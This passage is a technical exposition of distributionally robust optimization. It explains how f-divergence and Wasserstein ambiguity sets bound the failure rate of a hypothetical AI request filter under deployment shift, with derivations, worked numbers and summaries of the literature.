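# Ambiguity sets and the deployment shifts that a safety guarantee covers

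## What a distributionally robust guarantee promises

A distributionally robust guarantee is an upper limit on a system's average loss, or on its failure rate, that holds for every data distribution in a chosen set. People want such limits because they often use a system on different cases from the ones they tested it on, and an ordinary test result describes only the tested cases. The guarantee's value depends on which distributions the set includes. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the practice of choosing decisions or training models to perform well on the worst distribution in such a set. It developed in operations research and statistics before machine learning researchers adopted it.

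A distribution specifies which cases can occur and how probable each one is. A loss is a number that measures how badly the system does on a single case. The expected loss, or risk, is the sum of each case's loss multiplied by its probability: R(P) = Σ P(z) × ℓ(z), where P is the distribution, z runs over the cases and ℓ(z) is the loss on case z. (For a continuous z, an integral replaces the sum.) If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, the risk is the failure rate.

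For example, a filter might screen the requests people send to an AI system. Each request has a difficulty score z, and the filter fails exactly when z is at least 2.326. On the test data, z follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the filter fails on 1% of requests. The test distribution is called the nominal distribution, P. Requests that arrive once the filter is in use follow the deployment distribution, Q. A distribution shift occurs when Q differs from P.

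### Two ways for the world to change

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to label cartoons. The pictures look different, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. In conditional shift, the probability of each outcome given the input changes.

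For the filter, covariate shift means that hard requests become more common while the weak spot stays at 2.326. Conditional shift would occur if users found a phrasing that gets any request with a score of 2 or more past the filter. The failure rate would then rise from 1% to about 2.3%, but a chart of the incoming scores would look the same.

That second possibility is a problem for any guarantee based on a distance between inputs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an extreme example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and shift by a tiny amount, while the correct label changes from 0 to 1 everywhere. A predictor that always answers 0 goes from always right to always wrong.

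Experiments show a milder form of the same asymmetry. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gates that let a model's answer through only when it looks reliable enough, with a default target of 90% correct among the answers let through. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, accuracy under the old thresholds was 75.3%. Reweighting the old data to match the new mix brought it back to 93.5%, but the gate then answered fewer than half the requests. When they changed the outcomes but not the inputs, reweighting by input frequency could not help because those frequencies had not changed, and only fresh labels helped. At the more severe setting, the gate refused everything even with fresh labels.

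Much of the literature assumes covariate shift alone, which, as *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) puts it, "assumes away" changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. Real shifts usually mix the two, and *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) assumes this when it divides a drop in performance between them.

### The guarantee is an "if"

To get a guarantee, an analyst first picks a set U of distributions, the ambiguity set. The worst-case risk is the highest value of R over all the distributions in U. The guarantee is then a conditional:

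If Q is in U, then R(Q) ≤ the worst-case risk over U.

The inequality needs no evidence about the world, because the largest value in a collection is at least as large as any value in it, though computing that maximum often takes considerable work. The only empirical claim is the condition that the deployment distribution belongs to the ambiguity set.

*Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2022) describes the two extremes. If U contains only the true distribution, the problem is ordinary optimization under known probabilities. If U contains every distribution on the possible cases, only the single worst case matters. For the filter, neither extreme gives a limit that is much use in deciding whether to deploy. A set containing only P gives 1%, which repeats the test result. A set containing every distribution gives 100%, because one of them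 puts all its probability on requests with a score of 3.

Between the ends, the analyst has four things to choose.

- The type of set. It may allow bounded reweighting of the cases already seen, or bounded movement of cases to new places. It may instead admit every distribution with certain known averages, or only changes in named groups or named parts of the process that produces the data. These types give very different limits for the same filter.
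- The distance, for the types that use one. This is the rule that says how far apart two distributions are.
- The centre, which is the nominal distribution P. It may be the raw test data, which put probability only on cases somebody collected, or a model fitted to them, which spreads probability over cases nobody has seen.
- The radius r, the largest distance from the centre that the set allows.

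An ambiguity set defined by a distance D is a ball of radius r around P, written U = {Q : D(Q, P) ≤ r}. Instead of a distance and a radius, a set based on known averages uses tolerances, and a set based on named groups uses a list of the groups.

What a radius means depends on the distance used. A radius of 0.1 in total variation (the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event) lets a tenth of the probability move anywhere. The same radius in a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move on average, might let every request shift by a tenth of a point on the difficulty scale. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out that a distance poorly matched to the real uncertainty may need a larger radius before the ball includes the true distribution, and that the larger ball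 then also includes many distributions that nobody needed to guard against.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, want an ambiguity set to be rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence and small enough to exclude pathological ones. They also want it to be easy to specify from data and, ideally, to lead to a problem that standard software can solve. These last two criteria concern the analyst's convenience rather than the world, so a set can satisfy both and still miss every shift that is likely to happen.

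### From inventories to neural networks

Herbert Scarf was arguably the first to work this way, in 1958. His RAND paper, *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, concerns how much stock to buy before demand is known. Scarf assumed that the buyer knew only the mean and variance of demand, and he sought the order size with the highest worst-case expected profit. From the 1960s on, control engineers developed similar ideas for machines whose parameters vary, and the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later adapted those ideas to setting policy with a model that may be wrong. According to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, early work on DRO itself mostly used sets like Scarf's, defined by a few averages. Very different distributions can share the same averages, so these sets always include some that ample data would rule out. For this reason,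 in the years after Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye gave the field its present name in 2010, researchers turned to balls around the observed data, which shrink as more data come in.

### Two reasons for a radius

The ball should shrink because the people who designed it were mostly worried about having too little data. Suppose a tester tries the filter on 100 requests drawn from P. There is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none of them fails, and the tester would then record a failure rate of zero. That error would come from the small sample, not from any change in the world.

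To allow for sampling error, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn centre a ball of distributions on the sample and choose its radius so that, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the ball contains the distribution that produced the sample. The worst-case risk over the ball is then an upper confidence limit on the risk for new cases from the same source. The radius can shrink towards zero as the sample grows, though it may do so slowly. In the standard result for data with more than two dimensions, the radius shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as much data.

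If next year's users send harder requests, a million more test requests from this year won't narrow the gap between this year's requests and next year's. A radius that allows for such a change therefore can't shrink as the sample grows. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing bounds for DRO require the radius to vanish as data accumulate, so the method guards against overfitting but doesn't cover shifts of any real size. They cite several exceptions, but the survey by Kuhn and colleagues takes the more common approach. Its chapter on statistical guarantees deals with new samples from the same distribution and expressly leaves out guarantees for a different target. A reader who sees "distributionally robust" and "finite-sample guarantee" in one abstract could easily suppose that the guarantee covers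 deployment shift when it doesn't.

One radius can cover both sampling error and deployment shift if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as the usual Wasserstein distance does and the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not. The distance from the sample to Q is then at most the distance from the sample to its source plus the distance from that source to Q. An analyst can set an allowance for each and add them, though more data shrink only the first.

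Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish both problems from a third, contaminated data, where errors enter before anyone makes a decision and the statistician tries to undo them. Undoing them requires optimism about what the clean data looked like, whereas DRO guards against the worst that may happen after the decision.

Certificates for real safety filters can serve the first purpose without the second. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies language models that judge whether another model's responses are safe. Its bound combines the judge's error on the labelled sample with the length of a compressed description of its fine-tuning, and holds with 95% confidence. The paper reports informative bounds for five filter models on four benchmarks.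 The certified distribution may include jailbreak attempts, so a certificate can cover hostile requests. But the ambiguity set contains only one deployment distribution, so if the generating model, its system prompt, its sampling settings or the mix of prompts changes, the certificate has to be computed again on labelled data from the new distribution.

### Certifying a system and training one

The filter already exists, and its owner wants a number. That is certification: hold the system fixed and find the worst-case risk over U, or some upper limit on it. Training is a search over possible systems. If θ stands for a model's adjustable parameters, robust training looks for

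the minimum over θ of the maximum over Q in U of R(θ, Q).

Robust training can work as intended and still produce a model that nobody should deploy, because even the best θ may have a worst-case risk of 30%. Conversely, a model trained in the ordinary way may turn out to have a good certificate.

A subtler gap comes from the inner maximum. Training procedures usually search for a damaging distribution without ensuring that the one they find is the worst. The risk under that distribution is only a lower bound on the worst-case risk, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* proves that some models violate a safety property even though an attack designed to expose the violation will almost always fail to find it.

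In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) separate training a model from guaranteeing its robustness, a separation that has lasted. Finding the worst change to an input is computationally intractable for common kinds of neural network, so in training they drop the fixed radius and penalize each change to the data instead. This makes the search easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty is high enough. Training took five to ten times as long as usual. The guarantee is a separate result, an upper limit on the worst-case loss that anyone can compute from the data for any radius. They claim it only for "small to moderate" robustness.

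### Outside the set

If Q lies outside U, the guarantee does not apply, but the system may still work. Suppose every user began sending trivial requests with scores around −5. Q would be very far from P by almost any measure, but the filter would never fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of catastrophic failure modes, points out that a difference between distributions does not establish failure, because the outcome depends largely on which features changed.

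Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CARE*. CARE is a layer that flags likely omissions and invented statements in machine-written medical summaries, and its guarantee assumes that the documents in use come from the same population as those used to set its thresholds. To break this assumption, they applied the omission thresholds from each of five datasets to the other four. The target was that, on average, at most 15% of a document's true omissions should go unflagged. Nineteen of the 20 transfers met the target, and the other left 15.5% unflagged. The thresholds had left only about 2% to 10% unflagged on their home datasets, and this spare margin absorbed the shift. A smaller margin was not enough when thresholds for invented statements were set on short hospital discharge summaries and applied to long ones. They missed an invented statement in 17.5% of the long summaries, against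 the same target of 15%.

Theory can sometimes guarantee that performance declines gradually as Q moves away from the ball. For models trained with Wasserstein DRO, Li and colleagues bound the excess loss under Q by the sum of three terms: a constant L times the distance from Q to the nearest member of the ball, a penalty that grows with the radius, and a remainder that does not depend on the radius. The bound is therefore only slightly higher for a Q just outside the ball than for one inside it. But L limits how fast the loss can change as a case moves, and the filter's loss has no such limit. The filter handles a request with a score of 2.32 correctly, but shifting that score by 0.01 is enough to make it fail.

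## The case for bounded reweighting: f-divergence sets

Suppose 5% of the requests in the filter's test data ask for computer code, and the share rises to 15% after launch because programmers adopt the system. The proportions have changed, but no new kind of request has appeared. On one influential view, most deployment shift is like this, so the ambiguity set should contain the distributions obtained by reweighting P, with a limit on how uneven the weights can be.

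Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue for such sets because a model can do well on average and badly on some groups. Speech recognition, for example, can have a low overall error rate and still work badly for people with minority accents. A developer who knew which groups would grow could reweight the training data to match, but usually nobody knows the future mix, and the data may not record who belongs to which group. Bounded reweighting requires neither, because a distribution in which some group has grown is one of the reweightings whether or not anyone has named the group. The set also includes some conditional shifts, because the weights apply to inputs and outcomes together. If the data contain both harmless and harmful replies to the same prompt, a reweighting can make the harmful ones more common for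 that prompt.

Other researchers arrived at the same sets while working on different problems. Hansen and Sargent used Kullback–Leibler (KL) balls to address errors in economic models. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, in 2013, and Henry Lam were more concerned with sampling error. According to Kuhn and colleagues, Lam showed that one type of f-divergence ball gives the tightest possible confidence limit for large samples if its radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Duchi and Namkoong keep the radius fixed because they want to cover deployment shift.

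### Measuring how uneven the weights are

The density ratio t = Q(z)/P(z) is the factor by which case z becomes more or less common. An f-divergence applies a penalty function f to this ratio and averages the result over the nominal distribution:

D(Q‖P) = Σ P(z) × f(Q(z)/P(z)).

The function f has to be convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward, and f(1) has to be 0, so that a case whose probability stays the same adds nothing. Four choices matter here:

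- KL: f(t) = t log t − t + 1, with natural logarithms
- chi-squared: f(t) = (t − 1)²
- total variation: f(t) = ½|t − 1|
- reversed KL: f(t) = t − 1 − log t, which gives the KL divergence of P from Q instead of Q from P

When code requests rise from 5% to 15%, their ratio is 3, and the ratio for everything else is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. The divergence is therefore 0.05 × f(3) + 0.95 × f(0.89), which is 0.07 in KL, 0.21 in chi-squared, 0.10 in total variation and 0.05 in reversed KL.

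### Finding the worst reweighting

The worst-case risk over a KL ball is the largest average loss E_Q[ℓ] among all distributions Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ r. Searching over these distributions directly would be infeasible with many possible cases, but duality reduces the problem to choosing a single number, λ.

1. Take any positive λ. For every Q in the ball, r − KL(Q‖P) is zero or more, so adding λ times that amount cannot lower the total: E_Q[ℓ] ≤ λr + E_Q[ℓ] − λKL(Q‖P).
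2. Define a "tilted" distribution T that makes each case more common the higher its loss: T(z) = P(z) × exp(ℓ(z)/λ) / M. Here M is the average of exp(ℓ/λ) under P, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.
3. Taking logarithms gives ℓ(z) = λ log(T(z)/P(z)) + λ log M. Substituting this for the loss gives E_Q[ℓ] − λKL(Q‖P) = λ log M − λKL(Q‖T).
4. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The right-hand side is therefore largest when Q = T, where it equals λ log M.
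5. So for every positive λ, the worst-case risk is at most λr + λ log E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)].

The smallest of these limits over all λ equals the worst-case risk. If some λ gives KL(T‖P) = r exactly, this holds because T belongs to the ball and its risk equals the limit. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general result for every positive radius, along with a version for other f-divergences.

For the filter at radius 0.02, the best λ is about 0.77 and the limit is 3.6%. Choosing λ = 1 instead gives 3.7%, which is slightly loose but still a valid guarantee. The dual is useful in practice for certification because a search for λ that stops early still gives a valid limit, while a search for the worst distribution that stops early may give one that is too low.

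The exponential has a price. If the loss can be very large and its probability falls off too slowly, E_P[exp(ℓ/λ)] is infinite for every λ, and so is the worst-case risk. Chi-squared requires only a finite average of the squared loss. Duchi and Namkoong's dual for it, rewritten for the chi-squared radius r used here, is

the minimum over η of η + √(1 + r) × √(E_P[(ℓ − η)₊²]),

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Losses below the threshold η drop out, so a model trained on this objective concentrates on the cases it finds hard. It also has fewer effective data to learn from. For chi-squared, the gap between the trained model's worst-case risk and the best achievable one shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2). For a penalty that grows only as t^1.5, and so allows larger ratios, the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the gap takes eight times as much data instead of four.

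### A cap on the ratio

Under a simpler rule, no case may become more than 1/α times as common as it was under P. The worst distribution then puts all its probability on the cases with the highest losses, each raised to the cap, which together make up a share α of P. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over the worst α of cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). Its dual minimizes η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α over a single number η.

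Duchi and Namkoong show that Q obeys the cap exactly when P is a mixture in which Q has a share of at least α, so Q can be read as a group of people or topics within P. A CVaR of 0.2 at α = 10% means that no group making up a tenth or more of the test data has an average loss above 0.2, however the group is chosen. The cap of 10 allows code requests to rise from 5% to 15%, but not to 100%, since their ratio would then be 20. KL and chi-squared balls are also related to subpopulations, through mixtures of CVaRs at different levels, but Duchi and Namkoong found no precise way to translate a radius into a group size.

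CVaR provides little information about a system that rarely fails. If at least 1 − α of the losses are zero, CVaR equals the average loss divided by α, as *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) notes. The filter's CVaR is 10% at α = 10% and 100% at α = 1%. Someone could always define a group containing every failed request and just enough successful ones to reach the required share.

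### Cases that P never produced

If P gives a case no probability, the ratio Q(z)/P(z) is undefined. Moving probability q onto such new cases adds q times the limit of f(t)/t, as t becomes large, to the divergence. For KL and chi-squared this limit is infinite, so a ball of any finite radius excludes every distribution with new cases. The limit is ½ for total variation and 1 for reversed KL, so both admit new cases in limited amounts. Kuhn and colleagues tabulate these limits, and refer to Bayraksan and Love's 2015 classification of f-divergences for finitely many outcomes. If Q instead drops a case that P contains, reversed KL is infinite, while the other three divergences can stay finite.

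The phrasing that gets every request with a score of 2 or more past the filter is an example of this rule. Under P, a request scoring 2.1 never gets through, but after the phrasing spreads it always does. The pair "score 2.1, failure" is therefore new, and the pair "score 2.1, success" no longer occurs. The new pair makes KL and chi-squared infinite, and the missing pair makes reversed KL infinite. The total variation distance is only 0.013, the share of requests with scores between 2 and 2.326. If half the people sending such requests used the phrasing, no pair would disappear, and the reversed KL divergence would be 0.009. The full shift gives a failure rate of 2.3%, which is below the 3.6% limit from the KL ball only by luck, because the KL guarantee does not apply to this shift.

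The choice of centre matters as much as the choice of f. Suppose the tester who tries 100 requests and sees no failures uses those 100 results as the centre. Every distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball then consists of the same 100 successes with different weights, so the worst-case failure rate is 0% at any radius. An unrestricted total variation or reversed KL ball of radius 0.02 gives about 2%, provided that the tester considers failures possible. Ben-Tal and colleagues added the condition that Q must stay within the support of P, which makes the worst-case rate 0% for these balls too. Much of the later literature kept this condition, even for total variation, so readers need to check for it in any published guarantee.

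### One radius, several answers

The filter's loss is always 0 or 1, so a worst distribution can multiply the probability of every failing request by one factor and that of every other request by another. If q is the failure rate under Q, the divergence becomes

0.01 × f(q/0.01) + 0.99 × f((1 − q)/0.99).

Setting this equal to 0.02 and solving for q gives the filter's worst failure rate. For chi-squared, the expression simplifies to (q − 0.01)²/0.0099, so q = 0.01 + √(0.02 × 0.0099) = 0.024. For total variation, it is q − 0.01, so q = 0.03. The two KL equations have to be solved numerically.

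| Divergence | Admits new cases | Distance when code requests go from 5% to 15% | Filter's worst failure rate at radius 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | No | 0.21 | 2.4% |
| Total variation | Yes, unless restricted | 0.10 | 3.0% |
| KL | No | 0.07 | 3.6% |
| Reversed KL | Yes, unless restricted | 0.05 | 4.4% |

The order in the last column depends on the system, so it should not be read as a ranking of caution. The radius of 0.02 measures something different in each row. In total variation, it is the amount of probability that moves. Chi-squared squares the change in the ratio, so making a few cases much more common uses a lot of the radius, while making many cases slightly more common uses little. KL lies between the two. For a classifier that fails half the time, a radius of 0.02 gives a worst-case failure rate of 52% for total variation, 57% for chi-squared and 60% for KL, which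 moves total variation from the middle of the order to the bottom.

Even divergences with the same name can differ in scale. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of ½ in front of chi-squared, which makes it agree with KL for small changes. With that factor, the filter's worst failure rate at radius 0.02 is 3.0% instead of 2.4%. Anyone comparing two certificates therefore has to check them against the same shift, such as the tripling of code requests. At radius 0.02, none of the four covers that shift.

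### Near and far

An f-divergence compares the probability of each case under P with its probability under Q, without accounting for how similar one case is to another. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, consider this a basic defect. They give the example of a photograph from a poor camera that records too little contrast, so the blacks come out greyish and the whites dull. The nominal distribution is the histogram of grey levels in the photograph, from 0 to 255. Ideally, the ambiguity set would contain the histogram of the true scene and exclude that of a picture too dark to make out. But the true histogram is at a KL divergence of 5.05 from the recorded one, and the dark histogram is at 2.33, so any KL ball large enough to contain the true histogram also contains the dark one. The Wasserstein distance takes into account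 how far each pixel's grey level has moved, and by this measure the true histogram is closer, at 30.7 compared with 84.0 for the dark one.

Critics also object that f-divergence sets are either too strict or too loose about cases absent from the data. A KL ball around raw data contains no continuous distribution, even though most measured quantities vary continuously. Reversed KL lets a fixed amount of probability, which depends only on the radius, move to any outcome, however extreme.

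Both criticisms are strongest when the cases have a natural distance between them, as grey levels do. Languages and topics may have no such distance, and if so, a method that ignores distance loses nothing when their mix changes. Centring the ball on a smooth distribution also helps with the support problem. A KL ball of radius 0.02 around the filter's normal curve contains the same curve moved 0.2 points to the right, but a KL ball around 100 recorded scores contains no smooth curve, however large its radius.

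In *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out that an f-divergence ball around a raw sample can contain a continuous source distribution only if it contains every distribution. The confidence limits that Ben-Tal, Lam and others derived can still hold, because a ball that misses the true distribution can give a valid upper limit on the risk under conditions on how complex the loss functions are. Liu and colleagues avoid most of these conditions by combining KL with a small amount of Wasserstein movement, which lets the sample points spread out before they are reweighted. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) use a generative model, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling the data. Their set contains the distributions that such a model can produce while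 its reconstruction error on the original data stays below a limit. That limit also bounds the reversed KL divergence, so the set can include new cases, but only ones that the model can generate.

### What happens when a classifier trains on such a set

A more damaging result concerns classification, where these sets were supposed to be most useful. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved three theorems suggesting that the answer is no for f-divergence sets that stay within the support of P.

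The first covers any loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Given the worst weights for a classifier, we can replace the weights on all its errors by their average, and do the same for its correct answers. This leaves the weighted error rate unchanged and, because f is convex, does not increase the divergence. So the worst-case error rate depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate. Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case rate rises with the ordinary rate until the worst-case rate reaches 100%. Classifiers whose worst-case error is below 100% therefore rank in the same order by worst-case error as by ordinary error.

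A certificate from an f-divergence set of this kind is correct, but for a pass-or-fail loss it is the test failure rate put through a fixed formula, and it contains no further information about the system. Suppose one filter fails on 1% of requests, all of them in Welsh, and another fails on 1.1%, spread evenly over every language. Many people would call the second more robust to a change in users, but every such set gives the first a certificate at least as good, at every radius.

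Training usually minimizes a smoother substitute for the error count, such as the logistic loss, because the error count changes in jumps and is hard to minimize. The substitute also depends on how confident the classifier was. The second theorem covers these substitute losses. It assumes a differentiable f, full knowledge of the training distribution, a model flexible enough to represent any function, and a loss from a broad family that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Under these assumptions, robust training gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution puts probability.

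The third theorem applies to real models, which are limited and have finite data. It shows that any solution of robust training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a solution of ordinary training with a "steeper" loss, which penalizes badly wrong answers more heavily. The theorem covers differentiable losses and models with a single numerical output, including neural networks. Under a further mild condition, which always holds for KL, a steeper version of a standard convex loss is still a valid substitute for the error count on the training distribution. This result is weaker than the other two because a limited model trained with a steeper loss can end up with different predictions, and the theorem doesn't establish whether they will be better or worse after a shift.

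Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, using KL divergence with a radius of 0.5. In all twelve comparisons, f-divergence training had a higher average test error than ordinary training. By the first theorem, a classifier with a higher error rate can't have a lower worst-case error rate, so the method also failed to reduce that rate, which it was meant to minimize. Hu and colleagues suspect that the method was too sensitive to outliers.

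In *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021), Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a cap on the ratio, where the worst-case error is the ordinary error divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) calls it "essentially meaningless" to treat these criteria as distinct from average error when the loss is 0 or 1. Zhai and colleagues avoid this problem by randomizing. Suppose five classifiers are each 90% accurate, at least four of them are right on every case, and one is picked at random for each prediction. Average accuracy stays at 90%, but the expected error on the worst tenth of cases falls from 100% with a single classifier to 20%, because at most one of the five is wrong on any case. This gain is doubtful for a safety filter, since a person who can resend a blocked request will eventually get through.

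Hu and colleagues propose restricting the weights instead. The user sorts the data into groups, for example by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, and all the cases in a group share one weight. The weighting therefore can't single out the errors, and the filter that fails only in Welsh rightly does badly. For chi-squared and a moderate radius r, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus √r times the standard deviation of the risk across groups. Training on this objective lowered the worst-case error over group mixes in eleven of the same twelve comparisons and left it about the same in the other. On the census dataset *adult*, that error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The improvement depends on choosing groups that match the shift, and unrestricted reweighting was attractive because it didn't require that choice.

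### Losses that come in degrees

The first two theorems do not carry over to regression, where a model predicts a number and the same loss, such as the squared error, is usually used for both training and testing. A steeper loss can then give real protection. In a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong, 5% of the inputs followed a different line from the rest. As the radius grew, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly. If a single linear model is correct for all the data and the noise is symmetric with one peak, the robust and ordinary solutions coincide, so reweighting matters only when fitting some cases better means fitting others worse.

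A mistyped value is dangerous because it looks exactly like a hard case. Hu and colleagues warn that a robust regression can be extremely sensitive to outliers. The 2026 paper on CVaR gives a related example in which changing one data point can reverse the choice between two models. If the losses have heavy enough tails, the probability that one point can do this falls only slowly as the sample grows.

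Grading failures by severity also lets some certificates distinguish rare, severe failures from frequent, mild ones. Suppose one filter fails on 1% of requests with a loss of 1 each time, and another fails on 0.1% with a loss of 10. Both have an average loss of 0.01. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.02 gives a worst-case risk of 0.024 for the first and 0.055 for the second. CVaR at the 10% level is 0.1 for both, because all of each filter's losses fall within its worst 10% of requests.

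## The case for bounded movement: Wasserstein sets

Suppose users start to phrase their requests a little differently, and a request that would have scored 2.2 in testing now scores 2.4. The mix of topics is the same, but each case has moved slightly. On a second influential view, the cases a system meets in deployment are usually close to the ones seen in testing, but not identical. The ambiguity set should therefore contain the distributions produced by moving the cases in P, with a limit on the average distance they move.

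Researchers came to such sets with different problems in mind. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn wanted guarantees from small samples. Earlier methods for these sets needed slow global optimization, but Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that under mild assumptions the problem is convex, and in many cases a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, wanted to know how far to trust a convenient model. An insurer might model its reserves as Brownian motion, a continuous random path, although real reserves drop in steps as claims arrive. The model can be a good approximation, but no KL ball around it, however large, contains the real process. Gao and Kleywegt argued that moving cases gives more realistic distributions than reweighting them, and Sinha and colleagues wanted to protect neural networks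 against changes to their inputs that people can't see.

### Transport plans

A transport plan is a set of instructions for turning P into Q. It specifies an amount π(x, y) of probability to move from each case x to each case y. The amounts leaving x add up to P(x), and the amounts arriving at y add up to Q(y). The ground cost c(x, y) is the price of moving one unit of probability from x to y, and it is zero if the case stays where it is. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

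W(Q, P) = the minimum over π of Σ π(x, y) × c(x, y).

Suppose half the requests score 1 and half score 2 under P, while under Q half score 2 and half score 3. Let the ground cost be the difference in score. One transport plan raises every score by 1. Another leaves the 2s alone and moves the 1s to 3. Both plans have a cost of 1, which is the minimum, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The KL divergence of Q from P is infinite because P never produces a 3. If the requests that score 3 scored 300 instead, the KL divergence would still be infinite, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 149.5.

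The Wasserstein distance to a distribution that includes new cases depends only on how much probability must move and how far. A Wasserstein ball around 100 recorded scores therefore contains smooth distributions, as well as distributions on other sets of points, if its radius is large enough.

### Finding the worst movement

As with KL, duality reduces the search over distributions to a search for one number, λ. Blanchet and Murthy's argument has three steps.

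1. Take any λ of zero or more and any plan that costs at most r. The risk after the move is Σ π(x, y) × ℓ(y). The unspent budget, r minus the plan's cost, is zero or more, so adding λ times that amount can't lower the total: R(Q) ≤ λr + Σ π(x, y) × [ℓ(y) − λc(x, y)].
2. For each starting case x, the expression in square brackets is at most its largest value over all destinations. Write this as ℓ_λ(x) = the maximum over y of ℓ(y) − λc(x, y).
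3. The amounts leaving x add up to P(x), so R(Q) ≤ λr + E_P[ℓ_λ].

The smallest of these limits over all λ equals the worst-case risk. Blanchet and Murthy prove this for a very broad class of losses and ground costs, and Gao and Kleywegt independently prove a similar result. A move is worth making only if it raises the loss by more than λ times its cost.

A request that already fails has ℓ_λ = 1. A request below the threshold can stay where it is, for a loss of 0, or be raised to 2.326, for a loss of 1 minus λ times the distance. Raising it gives a larger loss only if it lies within 1/λ of the threshold. At radius 0.02 the best λ is about 1.38, so 1/λ is about 0.73. In the worst distribution, every request that scores between about 1.6 and 2.326 is raised to the threshold. These requests make up 4.5% of the total and move 0.45 points on average, which uses the full radius of 0.02. The failure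 rate rises from 1% to 5.5%, the share of requests that score 1.6 or more under P. Blanchet and Murthy show that, when P is smooth as it is here, the worst-case probability of a bad event equals the nominal probability of an enlarged version of that event.

The calculation also works for raw data. Suppose a tester tries 100 requests, none fails, and the five highest scores are 2.2, 1.9, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.6. A radius of 0.02 allows 2 points of movement in total. Raising the first four scores to the threshold takes 1.7 points, and the remaining 0.3 is enough to move about two-fifths of the fifth request's probability there. The limit on the failure rate is therefore 4.4%, whereas any KL ball around the same results gives 0%. Gao and Kleywegt prove that, whenever a worst distribution exists for raw data, there is one like this, in which each data point moves to a single place, except for at most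 one, which splits in two.

### How far a single case may go

The limit so far applies to the average movement, so a few cases may move far if the rest stay where they are. The order of the Wasserstein distance controls how heavily long moves count. For order p, the distance each case moves is raised to the power p and averaged over the plan, and the Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the smallest average any plan achieves. With order 2, moving a case twice as far therefore adds four times as much to the average. Order infinity counts only the longest move in the plan, so every case may move up to r but no further.

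In the example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the two plans cost the same under order 1. Under order 2, raising everything by a point costs 1, and moving half the requests by two points costs 2 before the root is taken. The effect on the filter is large:

| Order | Worst failure rate at radius 0.02 | Worst failure rate at radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 21% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Infinity | 1.05% | 1.7% |

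If every request becomes 0.2 points harder, the new distribution is at distance 0.2 from the old one under all three orders, and the filter fails on 1.7% of requests. For a ball of radius 0.2, order infinity also limits the failure rate to 1.7%. Order 1 only limits it to 21%, because its ball also contains distributions in which a fifth of all requests have moved up to the threshold, some of them by 1.5 points. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) notes that the literature rarely mentions the drawbacks of including so many kinds of distribution in an order-1 ball, and illustrates them by comparison with order infinity. But if a few users rewrite their requests completely and the rest change nothing, the order-infinity distance is as large as the biggest rewrite, while the order-1 distance stays small.

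The loss function also restricts the order. Squared error, for example, grows with the square of the distance. Under order 1, a share s of the probability can move a distance r/s, which adds roughly s × (r/s)² = r²/s to the risk. This grows without limit as s shrinks, so the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius. Gao and Kleywegt therefore recommend an order at least as high as the rate at which the loss grows.

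### The ground cost and the price of a changed outcome

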